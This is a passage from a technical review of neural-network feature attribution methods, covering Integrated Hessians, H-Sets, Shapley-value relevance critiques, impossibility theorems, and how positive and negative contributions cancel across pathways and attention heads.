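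Integrated Hessians did better than four other methods, including the Hessian at the input, on all five functions. It did about as well as two methods based on Shapley values, which are much slower. In a separate test on products, averaging over baselines from the training data found interactions better than a single baseline did.

These results support the ranking of pairs, but every simulated interaction involved only two features, so pair scores had no higher-order terms to cancel against. The tests also did not separately examine features with an IG score near zero.

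Janizek and colleagues also compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and the pair "not" and "bad" had a positive score. A simpler network predicted a negative review with 97.6% confidence, and its pair scores were mostly negative.

### The number of pairs

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 50 million pairs of pixels. Janizek and colleagues calculate that the computation for Integrated Hessians grows in proportion to the number of sample points and to the square of the number of features. Exact Shapley interaction scores take far more computation, which doubles with each added feature. Even estimating them from 200 samples would have taken about 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each.

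Checking a single suspicious zero requires only that feature's row of the table. The second derivatives involving that feature are the gradient of the output's partial derivative with respect to it, so computing them takes roughly one extra backward pass through the network at each sample point.

### H-Sets

For photographs, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, reduce the cost by using the Hessian only to find groups of interacting pixels:

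1. Divide the photograph into regions with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects.
2. Start from a pixel with a high IG score in one region.
3. Calculate its second derivatives with the other pixels at the input, and add those above a threshold.
4. Continue from the added pixels until the group reaches a maximum size, usually 2,000 features.
5. Repeat this for up to five regions.
6. Score each group by sampling subsets of it, taking the absolute rate of change as each subset moves towards the input, and averaging along the straight line.

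Mehrotra and colleagues found that SoftPlus produced noisy interactions, so they chose another approximation to the rectified linear unit. But the printed formula for the new approximation's slope jumps from 1 to 0 at zero, so the approximation is not smooth there.

The method would detect the signed product, because the mixed derivative of 1 exceeds the threshold of 0.5 and the absolute values prevent the two halves of the line from cancelling. It would miss the squared difference, because the rule as printed keeps only positive second derivatives and the mixed derivative there is −2. Even if the rule included this pair, the pair would score zero because the gradient is zero along the whole line.

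Taking absolute values also conflicts with two properties that Mehrotra and colleagues list for the method. The first is that the group scores add up to at most the change in output, but for the signed product the score is positive even though the output does not change. The second is linearity, but reversing the sign of the model leaves the scores the same.

The H-Sets evaluation used 1,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and from CUB, a bird dataset. The accuracy test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and measures how much accuracy falls, so a larger drop is better. MoXI, included for comparison, scores groups of image patches using Shapley-style interactions.

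| Photographs | Network | IG | MoXI | H-Sets | Seconds, IG | Seconds, H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 23.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 16.1 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 17.2 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 46.5 |
| Birds | VGG | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 25.0 |
| Birds | ResNet | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 18.5 |
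| Birds | DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 31.0 |
| Birds | MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 17.4 |

H-Sets comes first in every row, but its lead over IG on the bird pictures is only 0.02 to 0.05. Its heatmaps are more concentrated than IG's, partly because of the limit on group size. Raising that limit from 250 to 5,000 features lowered the measure of concentration from 0.99 to 0.85.

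Much of the result depends on using IG scores to choose the starting pixels. With random starting pixels, H-Sets did worse than plain IG on three of the four networks for bird pictures. When the Hessian threshold varied from 0.1 to 0.8 on one ImageNet network, the accuracy result stayed between 0.37 and 0.41. The interactions may therefore contribute less to the improvement than the choice of starting pixels. Choosing pixels by IG score also puts features with cancelled contributions at a disadvantage, because a pixel with an IG score of zero can enter a group only as another pixel's partner.

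## Whether a zero score is an error, and how often contributions cancel in trained networks

H-Sets skips pixels with an IG score of zero when choosing where to start. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the zero means. On one view, IG divides a change in output among the features, so a zero is correct for a feature with no net share in that change. Salek and Enguehard's No-Cancellation Completeness even requires both features of the squared difference to score zero. On the opposing view, the zero is misleading because people take it to mean that the model doesn't use the feature. This is false for the selector, where x1 scores zero but determines which of the other two features sets the output.

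The axioms favour the first view. They require a score of zero for any feature the function ignores, but a zero does not imply that the function ignores the feature. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* compares sensitivity, which requires a feature to appear in an explanation under certain conditions, with its own criterion, which requires every feature in an explanation to be justified by the model. An explanation of the selector that leaves out x1 satisfies both.

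### Three uses of a score

If an analyst wants to account for a change in the selector's output, zero is a correct score for x1, because x1's own movement along the straight line adds nothing overall. Other scores can also be correct, because other paths divide the same change differently.

A zero is much less useful for predicting what happens if one feature changes. In the signed product, x1 scores zero, but returning it alone to its baseline lowers the output by 2. Non-zero scores can mislead too. The selector's x3 scores ½, although returning it alone to 0 changes nothing, but returning x1 and x3 together lowers the output from 1 to 0.

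Sarpong and Commey distinguish a feature's attribution from its causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on the feature. They call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes work. Causal claims about the world need assumptions about how the data arose, but anyone who can run the model can test a feature's effect on the output without them, by changing the feature.

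The third use is finding every feature that the model relies on. A zero at a single input is unreliable evidence that the model ignores a feature. For a real-analytic model, a zero at every input in a region with positive volume does rule the feature out, but few people check a whole region.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* makes the opposite complaint, that many methods, including IG and Shapley values, give non-zero scores to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the target. For example, let x1 be a signal plus noise and let x2 be the noise alone. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly. IG gives x2 a non-zero score whenever x2 differs from its baseline, even though x2 by itself carries no information about the signal. The score correctly reflects the model's use of x2, but it is misleading if read as evidence that x2 predicts the target. Whether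 a zero or non-zero score is an error therefore depends on the question the score is meant to answer.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) asked how much anyone can infer about a model's behaviour from its attribution scores. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. The theorems require the model to come from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

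The user looks at the scores to choose between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether or not the output depends on this feature near the input. The theorems show that, in the worst case over models in the class, this is no better than guessing. The probability of being right when the first hypothesis holds and the probability of being right when the second holds add up to at most 1, and a coin toss also gives a sum of 1.

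For f = x1 + x2 at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), IG gives each feature a score of 1. Suppose we add a function g(x1) that falls from 1 to 0 as x1 goes from 0 to 0.9, then stays at 0. The new model is identical to the old one wherever x1 is at least 0.9, so no experiment near (1,1) could tell them apart. But x1's score drops to 0, because g depends only on x1 and falls by 1 between the baseline and the input. If g rose from −4 to 0 instead, x1's score would be 5. The same method can give any score to a feature that has no effect on the model's output near the input.

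The features in this construction do not interact. As x1 rises, its part of the output falls slightly and then recovers. Every monotone path gives the same scores, so averaging over these paths does not change them. x1's row in the Integrated Hessians table also contains only zeros. The theorems therefore cover more than cancelled interactions.

The theorems are also narrower than some summaries suggest. They limit what can be inferred about a model's behaviour from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but IG satisfies both of these properties. The theorems do not establish that IG divides the output wrongly, or how often trained networks resemble the worst case.

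Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features, and recourse (working out what a person could change to get a different decision). They advise defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can work better than more complicated attribution methods. Someone checking whether x1 matters near the input would try several nearby values of x1, with different values of the other features.

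### Logically relevant features with a Shapley value of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to define when a feature matters. Their classifiers take binary features and return 0 or 1. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

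Their first example is the selector with binary features. At (1,1,1) it has two abductive explanations. One consists of x1 and x2, because x1 selects x2 and x2 is 1. The other consists of x2 and x3, because the output is 1 whichever of them x1 selects. All three features are therefore relevant, but x1's Shapley value is zero.

This Shapley value has no fixed baseline. Features start out unknown, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and the method fixes them one at a time and records how the average output changes. The effect of fixing x1 depends on what is already fixed:

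| Already fixed | Average output before | Average output after fixing x1 | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ½ | ½ | 1/3 |
| x2 | ¾ | 1 | 1/6 |
| x3 | ¾ | ½ | 1/6 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The rise of ¼ and the fall of ¼ have equal weight, so they cancel. The full scores are (0, 3/8, 1/8), the same as those from Expected Gradients with baseline values of 0 or 1.

At (1,0,1) the output is 0, and the only abductive explanation consists of x1 and x2, so x3 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 1/8. If a fixed baseline of zero replaces the random values, IG and the baseline Shapley value both give (−½, 0, ½). Feature x3 then gets more credit, and x2, which is relevant, gets none because it equals its baseline value.

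Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables at all 16 inputs. In 7,800 of the functions (11.9%), a relevant feature had a Shapley value of zero for at least one input. They counted 43,008 such cases, about four per 100 function-input pairs. The reverse problem, an irrelevant feature with a non-zero value, occurred in 99.67% of the functions.

These figures count every possible function once, but training does not produce all functions equally often. The researchers also trained decision trees on six public datasets with 6 to 10 binary features and examined 3,200 predictions. They found no relevant feature with a value of zero, although irrelevant features often had non-zero values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives a more general construction in which the terms for a relevant feature cancel in pairs.

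#### The reply that relevance is a different measure

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a later report in the same series, addresses the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them is no refutation. It answers that a feature can be crucial to a prediction and still have a Shapley value of zero, while the feature with the largest absolute value plays no part in any explanation and is no use for changing the prediction. It adds that such cases disprove the usual interpretation of Shapley values as measures of influence.

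The answer counts against using the scores to decide which features to look at, but it is weaker as a refutation of the axioms. Huang and Marques-Silva quote a claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. A relevant feature with a score of zero does not contradict this, because the claim does not imply that every feature with a zero score lacks influence. The irrelevant feature x3, which gets a nonzero score, contradicts the claim only if "no influence" means irrelevance at one input. Feature x3 affects the output whenever x1 is 0, and the Shapley average includes those cases.

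Relevance is a yes-or-no property, so at (1,1,1) it treats all three features of the selector alike and does not divide the output among them. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest ranking features by how often they appear in abductive explanations, giving more weight to smaller explanations. Irrelevant features always score zero under this method. At (1,1,1), it ranks x2 first and gives x1 and x3 equal, non-zero scores.

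The drawback is computing time, because the number of abductive explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that a different formula is unlikely to avoid this difficulty. For a class of Boolean circuits called d-DNNFs, exact Shapley values take polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. A score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant would show whether the feature is relevant, so nobody can compute such a score in polynomial time for all these circuits unless P = NP. Decision trees are an exception, since fast algorithms can decide relevance in them.

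### Cancellation between pathways

The most direct measurements of cancellation in trained networks concern hidden neurons. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) split a network's output among its pathways. A pathway is a chain of neurons, one per layer, from an input feature to the output. It differs from IG's path, which runs through the space of inputs.

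By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input feature is a sum over the pathways between them, where each pathway's term is the product of the derivatives along it. Liu and colleagues integrate each term along the straight line from baseline to input. Adding the results for all pathways that start at one input feature gives that feature's IG score, and adding them for all pathways through one hidden neuron gives that neuron's contribution. Either total can be near zero when strong pathways of opposite sign cancel.

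Their small example computes a + b − a·b, with a hidden neuron c for the product. With a baseline of zero, the direct pathway from a contributes a, and the pathway through c contributes −a·b/2. The two cancel when b = 2, for any value of a. IG then gives a score of zero to a, although setting a to zero would change the output from 2 − a to 2.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 rectified linear units to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They first looked at a neuron in the first hidden layer that is active on pictures of a 3 but contributes almost nothing to the network's score for "3". Its contribution was small because large positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled across the 16,384 pathways from the neuron to that score, not because its downstream effects were all weak. The positive and negative totals were similar in size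 to those for other outputs where the neuron had a large net effect. Changing the baseline from black to grey, white or the average picture left these totals nearly the same.

They had picked this neuron because its contribution was often small when it was active, so it says little about how common cancellation is. To find out, they examined all 128 neurons in the layer for every combination of a digit class and an output, and kept the 12,400 cases with any contribution at all. For each case they:

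1. averaged each pathway's contribution over the pictures of that digit;
2. added up the positive contributions and the negative ones separately;
3. divided the sum of the two sizes by the size of the net contribution.

A ratio of 1 means no cancellation, and a ratio of 10 means the net contribution is a tenth of the total. Splitting each neuron's contribution among the 16,384 pathways, rather than among its 128 connections to the next layer, roughly tripled the ratio. Three networks trained from different random starting points had almost the same distribution of ratios.

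That change could only be an increase, because splitting a sum into smaller parts never reduces the sum of the parts' absolute values, so the informative result is how large the increase was. The procedure can also understate cancellation. Averaging over pictures hides a pathway whose contribution is positive for some pictures and negative for others, and integrating along the line hides a pathway whose contribution changes sign along it, as the features' contributions do in the signed product.

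A zero score can be correct even when the ratio is high. Suppose a network copies an input feature into two hidden neurons and gives them output weights of 10 and −10. The two pathways are strong but cancel exactly, so the function does not depend on the feature, and IG's score of zero is correct on either view. Networks that compute the same function always have the same IG scores, but they can differ greatly in how much their pathways cancel. The MNIST measurements therefore show how the networks carry out their computation, but not how many input features have misleading scores.

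### Cancellation between attention heads

Liu and colleagues also studied ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from a series of blocks. Each block contains 12 attention heads, which move information between parts of the picture, and a bypass around them. Using 50 ImageNet photographs from each of four classes, they measured the contributions of pathways through one head in block 1 and one in block 5. The positive and negative contributions were similar in size, so the net contribution was small. The main patterns of contribution also changed sign between pictures of the same class. Most of the output came through pathways that used the bypass in at least one of the two blocks.

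In language models, cancellation can lead researchers to overlook important components. *Activation patching* tests a component by replacing its activation with the value from a different prompt and running the model again. *Attribution patching* estimates the result faster by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. In 2024, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues reported that this estimate can miss a component whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −8, for a true total of 2. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −10, the estimate is zero. To make the two effects less likely to cancel, they repeat the gradient calculation with a different layer blocked each time and average the absolute values. The zero in this example is an estimation error, because the exact test would give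 2, whereas IG's zeros in the quadratic examples are exact.

Removing components one at a time can also hide interactions. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris discuss a check for interactions in a group of attention heads that takes little compute. It compares the effect of removing all the heads together with the sum of the effects of removing each one. If the two differ, some of the heads interact, but if they agree, either no heads interact or the interactions approximately cancel.

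The second possibility occurs when the output is A + B + C + A·B − A·C, where A, B and C each equal 1 when present and 0 when removed. Removing all three lowers the output by 3. Removing A, B or C alone lowers it by 1, 2 or 0, which also adds up to 3, so the check detects no interaction even though A interacts with both B and C. C also appears to have no effect, because its interaction with A cancels its own contribution of 1.

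MacLeod and colleagues describe dependence between heads in a real language model. Some heads copy a name to the output, and backup heads seem to do this only when the main heads do not. Liu and colleagues cite related work in which removing one head often makes others compensate. A head's measured effect can then be close to zero even though its direct contribution is large.

### Models with known rules

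With trained networks, it is often unclear whether an odd score comes from the attribution method or from something odd that the model learned. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *WOMBAT* by setting the weights by hand. They built 14 networks that each detect one chemical pattern in a molecule, given as a graph of atoms and bonds. The pattern's atoms have to occur together, so these models depend heavily on interactions.

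The researchers used a baseline in which all features are zero and checked whether IG ranked every atom in the pattern above every atom outside it. With the smoother of two output functions, IG did this on every molecule for 11 of the 14 networks. For the other three, it did so on 7,621 of 7,660 molecules, 964 of 1,137, and 29 of 31.

Matuszek and colleagues traced failures in two of these networks to credit that IG gave to atoms outside the pattern. One hidden unit detects a nitrogen atom with four carbon neighbours. Its activation at a fraction t of the way along IG's line is max(0, 4t³ − 3), which is zero until t reaches about 0.91. Just past that point, slightly more signal from any of the four carbons, including one outside the pattern, raises the output. The extra signal makes no difference at the actual input, but IG's score still includes its effect from earlier on the line.

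These 14 networks are a poor test for cancelled contributions. Their rules mostly require several atoms to be present together, so an atom in the pattern usually raises the output all along the line and has no negative contributions to cancel. The evaluation also sums the absolute values of the scores for each atom's features, so positive and negative scores within one atom cannot cancel.

Another hand-built network, with a more conventional design, did produce misleadingly low scores. It detects molecules that contain both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen. IG did not rank the atoms perfectly on any of 9,999 molecules. In the molecules the researchers inspected, it consistently missed the oxygen in the double bond and the atom bonded to the fluorine.

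Matuszek and colleagues attribute the zero to how IG handles bonds and to its baseline. The network needs an atom next to the fluorine, but that atom's features add nothing to the output, and IG scores features without testing what would happen if the bond were missing. The network also represents oxygen internally as a row of zeros, the same way it represents the baseline, an atom with all its features set to zero. Moving from the baseline to oxygen therefore changes nothing, so the zero is correct for the comparison IG makes but wrong as an answer to which atoms the rule requires. They leave open how often the failures they found occur in trained networks.

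### Nobody here has counted the zeros

None of these studies reports how often an input feature's IG score is zero because its contributions cancel. Janizek and colleagues showed with their "exclusive or" example that this can happen in a trained network. Myana and colleagues' explanation of their image results suggests that partial cancellation is common for background pixels, but they give no rate.

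Part of the count would take little extra computation, because IG already computes each feature's contribution at every sample point. A program could also add up the absolute values and report the ratio of that total to the net score, as Liu and colleagues do for hidden neurons. This would flag the signed product, but not the squared difference or the selector's x1, whose contributions are zero at every point, like those of an unused feature. Finding those cases would require second derivatives or evaluations away from the line.
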